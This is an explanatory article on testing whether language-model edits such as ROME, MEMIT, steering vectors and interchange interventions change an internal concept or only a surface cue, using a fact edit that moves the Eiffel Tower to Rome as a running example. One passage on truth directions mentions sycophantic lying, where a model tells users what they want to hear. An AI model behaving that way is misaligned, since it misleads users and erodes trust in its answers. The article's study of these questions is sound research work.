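# Testing on unseen inputs whether a model edit changed a concept

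## What a model edit is, and why a changed answer does not show a changed concept

A model edit is a deliberate change to a trained neural network. Researchers edit language models to correct outdated facts, remove dangerous knowledge or weaken an unwanted disposition. They also edit models to learn how they work, because if changing a component alters a behaviour, that component probably helps produce it. The usual evidence that an edit worked is a changed output. For example, a model that used to complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris" now completes it with "Rome", and the researchers report that they have changed what the model knows about the tower. But a much cruder edit would produce the same output, such as one that ties the words "Eiffel Tower" to the word "Rome" whatever the question. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to test the model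 on inputs that were not used to make the edit and for which the explanations predict different outputs.

### Where an edit can act

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Between input and output lies a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and the layer adds something to that list. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give a formula for this step. For a single token at layer $l$, it amounts to

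$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h$ is the token's hidden state. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's state by itself. The weights are the stored numbers that determine what attention and the MLPs compute. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt, while the model computes its hidden states afresh each time. An edit can therefore act on the hidden states or on the weights.

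Activation edits change hidden states while the model runs, without changing its weights. One method is to save a hidden state from a run on one prompt and insert it during a run on another. Meng and colleagues used a swap like this to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. They added noise to the tokens naming the subject, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then put back single hidden states from the run without noise. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Another method is to add a steering vector, which pushes the model toward or away from a behaviour. The vector is commonly computed by averaging the hidden states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference, as *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes. A researcher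 can also remove a direction. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 that seems to carry some piece of information, replacing a hidden state $h$ with $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$ removes its component along $d$. Some methods remove one concept and insert another. *iLens* (2026) first pushes a score for the old concept down towards 0.01, then pushes a score for its replacement up towards 0.99.

Weight edits change the model's stored numbers, so they remain in place for every later prompt. Some are small and targeted. Rank-one model editing (ROME), Meng and colleagues' method, rewrites one matrix in one layer so that the model's internal code for a subject retrieves a new property. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers to handle thousands of facts at once. Fine-tuning is less targeted because it continues ordinary training on new examples, and the training procedure determines which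 weights change.

The two families are closely related. Each column of an MLP's output matrix is a fixed direction that one neuron adds to the hidden state in proportion to its activity. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) points out that rewriting the column is therefore equivalent to installing a steering vector that switches on under a condition. That condition matters a great deal. It might be that the text concerns the location of a certain tower, or only that a certain name has appeared. Researchers also use both families for the same job. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compares ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and prompt instructions, and then achieves strong factual edits by steering alone.

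### Concepts and surface cues

Researchers still disagree about what a concept in a neural network is, but testing an edit only requires a definition that yields testable predictions. Here, a concept is an internal variable that the model uses in the same role across wordings, formats and tasks. A surface cue is a word, format or other incidental feature that accompanied the concept in the inputs researchers used to build the edit. If an edit changed the concept, every output that depends on the concept should change, whatever the wording, and other outputs should stay the same. If the edit changed only the response to a cue, its effect should appear wherever the cue does, including on questions unrelated to the concept, and should disappear when the cue is missing.

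*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which is about erasing knowledge from models, tests the difference. After an edit meant to erase Harry Potter, it prompts the model with sentences that contain the token "Harry" but have no connection with the books. If the model had trouble with those sentences, it would mean that the edit had affected the name as well as the character.

Cues of this kind affect real edits, but in one study most of the damage occurred without them. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, edited facts with a weight-editing method called AlphaEdit and then gave the model prompts about unrelated facts. The model's top answer changed on 57% of the prompts that shared the edit's wording and on 49% of those that did not.

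### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The Eiffel Tower edit comes from Meng and colleagues, who present it on their project page under the motto "Knowing differs from saying". The table below lists predicted outputs, not experimental results, for two idealised models after such an edit. In the first model, the edit has changed the fact about the tower's location, while in the second it has only added a link from the words "Eiffel Tower" to the word "Rome".

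| Prompt | If the fact has changed | If only the link is new |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | Rome | Rome |
| Paraphrase: "The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is" | Rome | Rome |
| Nearby sights: "What can I visit within a short walk of the Eiffel Tower?" | The Colosseum, the Pantheon | "Rome", or the same Paris sights as before |
| Negation: "The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of" | Any city but Rome | Rome |
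| Another Paris landmark: "The Louvre is in the city of" | Paris | Paris, but Rome if the prompt also mentions the Eiffel Tower |
| French: "La tour Eiffel se trouve dans la ville de" | Rome | Paris |

The columns agree on the first two rows, and more paraphrases would not separate the two explanations. Under either one, the model will answer "Rome" to a hundred rewordings that all name the tower and ask for its city. Paraphrases do rule out the cruder explanation that the model has memorised one exact sentence. That was a real achievement in 2022, when ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL made the new answer more probable than the old on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases.

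How little such scores can mean is clear from Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They used MEMIT to edit Llama-3.1-8B, and the edits succeeded on 99.4% of paraphrases. Then they asked the edited model different questions about the same subjects, questions to which the new answer was simply wrong. In 72.9% of cases the model still rated the new answer above the correct one, against 2.2% before editing. The equivalent for the tower would be a model that names "Rome" as its engineer. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) calls this a subject-dominant shortcut. If $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation that the prompt asks about and $o^*$ the new answer, the edited model has

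$$P(o^* \mid s, r) \approx P(o^* \mid s)$$

so that, once the subject has appeared, the question makes almost no difference.

Ye and colleagues also explain why the edit itself cannot prevent this. An editing method adjusts the model until it gives the desired output on the strings in the edit request. Every other prompt has probability zero in that request, so the method incurs no penalty for what the model outputs there. Many different edited models, perhaps infinitely many, fit the request equally well and disagree elsewhere. The one a researcher gets depends on the method, including details that nobody regards as part of the theory, such as the learning rate. When Ye and colleagues lowered one learning rate in MEMIT from 0.5 to 0.01, it did better on every measure they compared than MEMIT-LTI, a version with constraints designed to prevent this kind of overfitting.

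### How far the other rows separate the two

The remaining four prompts do better, but none of them is decisive alone.

The nearby-sights row looks like the most convincing one, but an edit could pass it by linking the landmark to Roman vocabulary in general, without changing the model's geography. When Meng and colleagues asked their edited model about places near the tower, it named places in Rome. A broad link of this kind would also produce answers such as the Colosseum. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used the ROME editing method to move the Louvre to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. Mentioning the Louvre then also raised the score of "Vatican" and led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Evidence from inside the network is open to the same doubt. For the Paris-to-Rome edit, *Circuit-Diff* (2026)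 lists internal features that appear, including ones for Roman history and the Church, and features for French history that disappear. Either a changed concept or a link to Roman vocabulary could explain these changes.

Negation is a harder test for an edit that only links cues to an answer, because the negated prompt keeps every cue but reverses which answers are right. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes edited models failing on negated prompts, and questions whether anything guarantees that an edit acts on meaning rather than on a shortcut. Its example is an edit that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. But some language models handle "not" badly even before editing, so a failure counts against the edit only if the unedited model handles the same sentence correctly.

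The Louvre row, as it stands in the table, catches an edit so broad that every landmark moves to Rome. But its prompt never mentions the Eiffel Tower, so it doesn't trigger a link from those words to Rome. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues triggered such links by placing the edited statement in front of each prompt about a neighbouring fact. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the share of neighbouring facts on which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 76% to 14%. The added sentence itself caused part of that drop, since the unedited model also fell, from 78% to 52%, but the edit accounts for the larger part. Standard scoring still leaves this test out. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) scores its edits on the edit prompt, its paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, which are the three kinds of prompt on which the table's two columns agree.

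The closest detailed figures for the French prompt are for Chinese. In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT. Edits in English scored 75% in English and 44% in Chinese, and edits in Chinese scored 63% in Chinese and 20% in English. Even the lower figures probably overstate the transfer. PMET, another method they tried on the same model, scored about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language the edits were in, which suggests that a model can reach those levels with hardly any successful editing. Transfer to European languages may be somewhat better. *Breaking Boundaries* (2024) reports a success rate of around 0.48 in German for ROME edits made in English. A model may also store a fact separately for each language. In that case, the edit would have changed all there was to change in English, and the claim that it changed "the fact" would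 have wrongly assumed a single variable shared across languages.

A real edited model can draw correct consequences from a new fact and still have a crude link between the subject and the new answer. Ye and colleagues put multi-step questions to edited chat models in ordinary conversation and scored whether their reasoning was in line with the new facts. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 with ROME edits and 6.4 without edits. But the same edits made the model prefer the new answer on 67% of other questions about the subject. Testing for one of these effects therefore does not show whether the other is present.

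A changed answer also does not show that the old fact is gone. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that deletes between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer, using a set of ROME or MEMIT edits whose original answers they knew. When they applied the mask to edits outside that set, the model preferred the original answer again in 68% to 82% of cases. The mask contained no information about those facts, so the old answers must still have been recoverable from the model. The new edits involved the same ten relations as the training set, so the study did not test whether one mask would work on other kinds of fact.

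### Unseen inputs, in and out of distribution

An unseen input is one that researchers did not use to build, fit or tune the edit. The term does not specify how the input differs from the ones they did use. An in-distribution input is of the same kind, such as another English sentence that names the tower and asks for its city. If the input is of a different kind, such as a question about a walking route or a sentence in French, it is out of distribution. Usage varies, and Ye and colleagues apply "out of distribution" to anything that did not appear explicitly in the edit request or in earlier training, which would include many paraphrases.

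The boundary also depends on which behaviour is under test. In *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers, including some edited to recognise vehicles on snow. Blurred pictures of vehicles on snow test whether the edit still works, and blurred pictures of everything else test how the edit affected the rest of the model. Accuracy fell on both tests, but it fell less when the editing method changed only a small part of the network.

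An informative test needs a discriminating input, one on which "the edit changed the concept" and "the edit changed a cue" predict different outputs. The negated sentence is one, although it differs from the original prompt by a single word. A paraphrase in the style of a Victorian guidebook may be much further from the inputs used to make the edit, but it isn't discriminating, because both columns of the table still give "Rome".

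Three research traditions ran into this problem separately. In causal abstraction, researchers swap internal states between inputs to test whether a network carries out a hypothesised algorithm, and they have to ask whether a swap that works on the pairs they fitted it to also works on new ones. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) applies a similar check to an activation edit. When the edit was built from other contexts and tested on one left out, it raised a model's estimated belief in the target function from 0.01 to 0.94, while a random direction left it at 0.01. Researchers in knowledge editing began by testing edits on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, then moved on to the consequences that a changed fact ought to have. Safety researchers steered models away from harmful behaviour, or trained new beliefs into them, and then had to ask whether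 the change would hold outside the prompts they had used to develop it.

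## Writing down in advance what the edit should change

A claim such as "this edit changed which city the model places the Eiffel Tower in" does not specify which outputs would count against it. To test the claim, researchers first need to turn it into three lists: outputs that must change, outputs that must stay the same, and discriminating inputs, for which the output depends on whether the edit changed the concept or a cue. They need to write all three lists before they run the edited model on any of the inputs.

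### Three lists for one edit

For the tower, the must-change list would include the country it stands in, the language of the street signs around it, and whether a visitor staying in Paris can walk there. The must-stay list would include the tower's height, its engineer, the location of the Louvre and the capital of France. Discriminating inputs can come from either list. For example, a bare link to "Rome" could make the model name the wrong engineer, but a change in the tower's location should not.

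The must-stay list can't include every question that doesn't mention the tower, because the answer to "What is the tallest structure in Paris?" should change if the tower is no longer there. Other questions have no settled answer. The tower was built for a world's fair in Paris in 1889, and the claim that it is in Rome doesn't specify whether somebody moved it or it always stood there. Researchers have to decide which they mean, or leave such questions out.

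Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, faced the same problem in a setting where they could compute the right answers. They trained a small network to predict the motion of two colliding objects, then edited its hidden state once so that one object would continue as if its velocity had been different. Both positions stay the same at the moment of the edit, but the later positions, the time of any collision and the speeds after it may all change. Liu and Chen therefore took the correct paths from a physics simulator and required only the quantities that the new velocity would not affect to stay the same.

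An edit needs to pass both lists. An edit that does nothing passes every must-stay item, and one that makes the model answer "Rome" to everything passes every must-change item whose new answer is Rome. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, make the same point about tests of reasoning. They recommend pairing variants that alter only a task's surface with variants that alter the relation needed to solve it. A model that is stable under the surface changes may just be ignoring them, and one that reacts to the changed relation may just be unstable.

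Testers write the lists first because anyone who writes them afterwards can find some concept that the edit changed. Suppose the edited model names Roman sights and Italian street signs but still sends visitors to the tower on the Paris metro. A tester could easily say that the edit changed "the tower's surroundings" and that transport was never part of the claim. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a general form of this problem. They imagine a network that follows an algorithm for judging whether things are the same, except that it treats one pair of different inputs as identical. An observer can say that the network runs the algorithm and misrepresents that pair, or can write the exception into the algorithm, which then fits the network perfectly.

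Before their confirmatory test, Liu and Chen fixed the strength of the edit, the pass thresholds and the number of newly trained networks that had to pass (two out of three). Two networks passed in full, and the third fell short on one of two groups of test cases. A random change of the same size passed on none of the three networks. In a separate trial, they edited an object's position instead of its velocity. Under their rule, a better predicted path would not count if a random change, or one aimed at the wrong object, did about as well. The position edit failed those controls.

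### Scoring what changed and what stayed

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, put numbers on the first two lists, though they measure hidden states and not outputs. Completeness is the degree to which an edit transformed the property it targeted. Selectivity is their word for specificity, the degree to which it left other properties alone. To read both, they train a validation probe, a separate classifier that takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each value of a property. If $Z$ is the target property and $W$ is one that should stay the same, then for an edit that replaces one value of $Z$ with another

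$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}_Z, P_Z^*) \qquad\qquad s = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat{P}_W, P_W)$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the probe's output distribution after the edit, $P_Z^*$ is the distribution it would output after a perfect edit, and $P_W$ is its output distribution before the edit. The distance $\delta$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Dividing by $m$, the largest distance possible in each case, makes selectivity run from 0 to 1 as well. Canby and colleagues average completeness and selectivity over many inputs to get $C$ and $S$, then combine them into a single score, reliability, which is their harmonic mean $2CS/(C+S)$. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0.

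They tried this on BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should fill the blank with "locks" rather than "lock" because "boy" is singular. The target property is the subject's number, and the property to leave alone is the number of the other noun, "keys". In the last layer, a method called AlterRep, which pushes the hidden state across the boundary between singular and plural, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. FGSM, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, scored 0.89 and 0.40. INLP, which is meant to erase the subject's number, scored 0.33 and 0.78. Stronger settings made the edits more complete up to a point, after which selectivity fell. Gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

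INLP's low completeness is surprising, because AlterRep used the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the idea of erasing a property. Swapping "boy" for "boys" produces an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so a probe trained on real sentences has no examples of that state in its training data. The lists have the same problem. If an edit replaces Paris with Rome, each must-change item has a definite new answer, but if an edit erases Harry Potter, the researchers have to decide how a model with no knowledge of him would answer a question about his school.

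High scores on both measures do not rule out the cue explanation. In ordinary text the grammatical numbers of the two nouns may be correlated, so a probe that appears to detect the subject's number could be detecting the other noun's. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the validation probes on sentences in which neither number predicted the other, and kept those sentences separate from the ones used to build the edits. But every test sentence came from the same Wikipedia collection, and they measured selectivity against only one other property. Any other cue that accompanies plural subjects throughout that collection could raise completeness without lowering selectivity.

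### Why discriminating inputs carry the evidence

A short calculation shows how much a passed test should change a researcher's mind. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the edit changed the concept rather than a cue are

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{concept})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{cue})}$$

The probabilities in this table are invented. Each row starts from even odds, or 50% confidence that the concept changed.

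| Test input | Chance of a pass if the concept changed | Chance of a pass if a cue changed | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Negation | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% | 18% |
| Distant task | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% | 39% |

A passed paraphrase raises confidence by about one percentage point because the researcher expected it under both explanations. A passed negation multiplies the odds by eight. With these numbers, it would take 39 passed paraphrases to have the same effect, even if each were independent evidence, which rewordings of a single question rarely are. Paraphrases are more useful as a quick screen, since a failed one is stronger evidence than a passed one.

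The result depends on the two probabilities, which researchers can estimate rather than guess. To estimate the first, they can test the unedited model on negated sentences about facts it already knows. If it gets only half of them right, the 0.80 should be nearer 0.50, and a pass would raise confidence to 83% instead of 89%. To estimate the second, they can train a crude link between a name and a word into a copy of the model and count how often that copy passes.

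The calculation also compares only two explanations. There are many possible cue accounts, and an input that separates the concept from one of them may not separate it from another.

### How far to move from the inputs that built the edit

Different kinds of unseen input rule out different rivals. The table runs roughly from near to far.

| What is new | Example | Rival explanation that a pass counts against |
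|---|---|---|
| Items | For an edit built from many examples, one that the researchers left out | The edit works only on those particular examples |
| Wording | "In which city is the iron tower that opened in 1889?" | The edit depends on one sentence or, as here, on the tower's name |
| Format | A multiple-choice question where the answer is a letter | The edit only raises the score of the word "Rome" in sentences to complete |
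| Language | The original question in French | The edit depends on English words |
| Inference | "Is the Eiffel Tower north or south of the Alps?" | The edit links the name directly to "Rome" and to nothing else |
| Task | Planning three days of sightseeing in Paris | The edit affects only questions about the tower |

The order is only approximate. For a model trained almost entirely on English, a question in French may be further from the edit than an inference in English. A change of format can also fail to show whether the concept changed. If "Rome" is the only option connected to the edit, a model can pick it just by associating it with the tower's name.

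Distance also makes a failure harder to interpret. When the edited model puts the tower on its Paris itinerary, the edit may not have reached the concept, or the model may have copied a standard tourist route without using the tower's location. Because of the second possibility, the distant task in the previous table has only a 0.40 chance of a pass even if the concept changed. Passing it raises confidence as much as passing the negation does, but failing it lowers confidence only to 39%, against 18% for a failed negation. Inputs at intermediate distances help show where the effect stops.

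Kim and Kim warn that a variant meant to preserve a concept may also make the task harder or introduce a new cue, so they recommend matched controls. For the French question, a control would be to ask the same model in French about landmarks that the edit did not target. If it gets those wrong too, its failure on the tower is weak evidence about the edit.

### Why a concept should transfer at all

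Whether an edit must do more than work as intended on the prompts that matter depends on what it means for part of a network to represent something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it carries information about that property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

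The first two criteria, information and use, can be tested directly. A pattern carries information about a property if a classifier can learn to read the property from it and still succeeds on inputs it did not train on. To test for use, a researcher reduces that information, leaves everything else in the activations unchanged and checks whether performance drops. The third criterion, misrepresentation, is meant to explain mistakes. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation requires an internal state that can be wrong about parts of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The criterion is still useful for factual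 edits, because moving the tower to Rome is a deliberate misrepresentation. If the edit reached the right variable, the model should make the mistakes that follow from that location and no others.

Harding does not offer the criteria as strictly necessary and sufficient. They apply relative to a task, which Harding defines as a finite set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. So even if a component met all three criteria on the prompts used to build an edit, we could not conclude anything about other prompts.

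Geiger, Harding and Icard look beyond the original task with the example of a child who sees two pairs of things and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. An obvious algorithm is to compare the things within each pair, then check whether the two results agree. Suppose the child succeeds when the first pair are shapes and the second pair are faces. A psychologist might explain this by saying that the child follows the algorithm and has an internal state that stands for sameness. The psychologist then replaces the faces with arrows pointing up or down, which the child can already tell apart. The algorithm should still work. If the child fails, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the first test missed the relevant competence, and that the internal state stood at best for "sameness within some limited domain".

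Their reason is that researchers see only a small sample of what a system does and want explanations that help them predict what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. The tasks they care about are also open-ended, so nobody can list every case in advance. An explanation that holds only for the tested inputs is little help in making these predictions.

Geiger and colleagues concede that a mapping between an algorithm and a network can show that the network implements the algorithm without explaining the network's behaviour on new inputs. Controlling the network in the way the algorithm predicts is enough to show implementation, and for a single precisely defined behaviour it is hard to see what more researchers could ask for. But a theorem shows that with no limits on the mapping, almost any network implements any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues argue that a mapping can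 predict behaviour on new inputs only if it picks out parts the network uses to process them.

Claiming that an edit controls a model's output is different from claiming that it changed a concept. A company that only needs its chatbot to give a new address in reply to one standard question can test just that question. Researchers who say they changed what the model represents are also predicting how it will respond to inputs they have not tried.

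Geiger and colleagues also cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea's stricter view that a claim about representation is justified only if the supposed representation is central to how the system generalises. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) contains an earlier version of the argument. Trained networks often classify new samples correctly, and the hidden states for those samples often fall into clusters that formed during training. The raw inputs are new, so they cannot explain the success by themselves. Shea infers that the new samples share some property with the old ones and that the clusters track it. This is an inference to the best explanation, and Shea accepts that a network could in theory generalise by luck.

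Shea also retells a story about a network that learned to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks and then failed on a new batch. In the first batch, the photographs with tanks were all taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned the difference in light. The researchers never published the case, and it is better taken as an illustration than as evidence. But it illustrates why requiring a network to generalise is not enough. If the new photographs had followed the same timetable, the network would probably have passed. Success on new samples shows that a network tracks some property, but identifying that property requires photographs that separate tanks from morning light, such as one of a tank in the afternoon.

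### When a real concept has a narrow domain

The child who fails with arrows may still have a concept of matching facial expressions. If so, requiring transfer seems too strict, because we would mistake a real concept that applies only to faces for a mere cue.

Research on truth gives this objection some support. Many researchers have looked for a "truth direction" in a model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that such directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed how well the directions generalised. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that classifiers for truth transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells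 users what they want to hear. Training on all the domains together restored strong performance, so a general direction existed alongside others that were specific to one domain or shared by a few.

A failed transfer therefore shows only that the edit did not act on a general variable; the model may still have one. In the same experiments, domain-specific directions steered more effectively than general ones. This suggests that anyone who chooses the edit with the strongest effect on the prompts used to develop it will probably choose a narrow one.

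Despite this objection, researchers still need to test on unseen inputs, but they should limit their claim to a particular domain. An edit that works on factual statements and fails on flattery may have changed how the model represents the truth of factual statements. If so, it should also work on new facts, wordings and formats within that domain. *Representation in large language models* objects to tying representation to a task in a general theory, but accepts it for practical purposes like Harding's. Testing an edit is such a purpose, provided that the researchers name the domain beforehand.

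Liu and Chen did so, defining the scope of their claim by the states of the two objects, the type and size of the edit, and when they applied it. They then tested near the edges of that scope. The procedure they had fitted at one moment also worked at four neighbouring ones. They had fitted it only to changes in one component of an object's velocity, but it also handled changes in both components at once, in a median of 90% of cases for one family of networks and 98% for another.

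Unless researchers name the concept's domain in advance, they can explain away any failure by saying the concept is real but local, then narrowing the domain to the inputs that passed. The domain's boundary also has to depend on the content of the inputs. A local concept is a reasonable explanation if the edit works on factual statements but not on flattery. But if the effect disappears whenever a particular phrase is missing, the edit changed the model's response to that phrase rather than the concept.

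## Swapping internal states between inputs and scoring on new pairs

If a model uses a concept as a variable with the same role across many inputs, researchers should be able to copy the variable's value from the model's run on one input into its run on another and predict the output. Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. Researchers write down a simple algorithm the network might follow and guess which part of a hidden state holds one of the algorithm's variables. They then copy that part from one run into another, which is called an interchange intervention, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if every change to the algorithm's variables has the same effect as the matching change to the network.

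### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tried this on the same-or-different task from the example of the child with shapes and faces. Each input is four objects, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the right output is True if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues represented each object by a random list of numbers and trained a three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly. Their main hypothesis was that the network follows the same algorithm as the child, with two intermediate variables:

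$$P = (w = x), \qquad Q = (y = z), \qquad \text{output} = (P = Q)$$

Suppose a researcher thinks that part of the first layer holds $P$. The researcher first runs the network on a base input, say (A, A, B, B), where $P$ and $Q$ are both true and the output is True. The researcher then runs it on a source input, say (C, D, E, F), where $P$ and $Q$ are both false and the output is again True. Finally, the researcher repeats the base run, but replaces that part of the first layer with its value from the source run and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. According to the algorithm, $P$ is now false while $Q$ is still true, so the output should be False.

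This pair makes a good test because the network outputs True on both inputs without a swap. The output would stay True if the swap had no effect or if it carried over the source's final answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted. For $N$ swaps,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's output after swap $i$, $y_i^*$ is the output that the algorithm predicts, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The network outputs in this small example are invented.

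| Base | Source | Base output before the swap | Predicted after swapping $P$ | Network after the swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | C, D, E, F | True | False | False | Yes |
| A, A, B, B | C, C, E, F | True | True | True | Yes |
| A, B, C, C | D, D, E, F | False | True | False | No |
| A, B, C, D | E, E, F, F | True | False | False | Yes |

The IIA is 3/4, or 75%. The second swap is weak evidence, because $P$ is true in both inputs and the algorithm predicts no change. If half of the swaps were like that, an edit that did nothing would score 50%, so an IIA of 50% on this task is no evidence that the researchers have found anything.

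### Learning where a variable is

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables, so swapping whole neurons can miss a variable that is there. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs True only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The output is True if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's $h_1$ should make the output True if $h_1$ holds only the first input. But the sum after the swap is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays False. The neuron $h_1$ also contains some of the second input. Rotating the hidden state by 20 degrees separates $x_1$ and $x_2$ into their own coordinates. Swapping the $x_1$ coordinate makes $h_1 + h_2$ equal 1.88, so the output is True as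 predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation from examples:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions, $k$, in which to look for the variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both hidden states with the same matrix $R$.
3. Replace $k$ coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
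4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run on the base input.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat for many pairs, then fix $R$ and calculate the IIA.

If the rows of a matrix $U$ are the $k$ directions that DAS has learned, each swap replaces the base state with

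$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + U^\top U\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

On the task with two pairs, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while a search through groups of neurons reached at most 60%. DAS scored only 49% to 55% in every layer when the hypothesis was an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest of the computation to the last step.

A second experiment shows that a variable can be mislabeled even when the score is perfect. It used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another, on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "sitars" and "instruments". DAS found a part of layer 9 that seemed to hold whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside that part and split it almost perfectly into separate codes for the two words. The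 model was storing the words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same split failed on the two-pairs network, with an IIA of about 51%, so that network does appear to store sameness rather than the objects.

A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to swap, which makes it practical for larger models. Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model. Alpaca had to decide whether a price lies between two bounds, and the hypothesised algorithm checks each bound separately before combining the results.

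### What is new about a new pair

Copying a whole hidden state from one run to another requires no fitting, but DAS has to fit a rotation of that state. For BERT, whose hidden state has 768 numbers, the rotation has 294,528 adjustable values. With so many, DAS can find directions that work only for the names or sentence patterns in its training pairs. Geiger and colleagues reported IIAs for the same pairs they used to fit the rotation, so those scores do not rule this out.

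Researchers usually set aside a random part of the data for testing. The test sentences are then new, but most of their names and templates also appear in the rest of the data. To test on new names or templates, researchers can hold out every sentence that contains a certain name or is built from a certain template.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that includes both kinds of split. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with attributes such as country, language and continent. In a typical test, the model receives "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces the supposed continent variable with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to Asia. If the researcher makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be French. The Cause score, which corresponds to the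 must-change list, is the share of swaps that change the target attribute correctly. The Iso score, which corresponds to the must-stay list, is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The final score is the average of the two. The multi-task version of DAS (MDAS), which trains on both goals at once, did best of the methods compared on Llama2-7B.

*MIB* (2025), a wider benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, adds a private test set that method developers never see. Its tasks include indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

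| Split | What is new in the test pairs | What they still share with the training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The particular sentences | Names and templates |
| RAVEL, "Entity" | The cities, people or other entities | All the templates |
| RAVEL, "Context" | The templates | All the entities |
| *MIB*, private IOI test | The names and the objects that people give | The basic sentence structure |

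Neither of RAVEL's splits puts a new city into a new template, so a map that works only when either the city or the template appeared in training could pass both.

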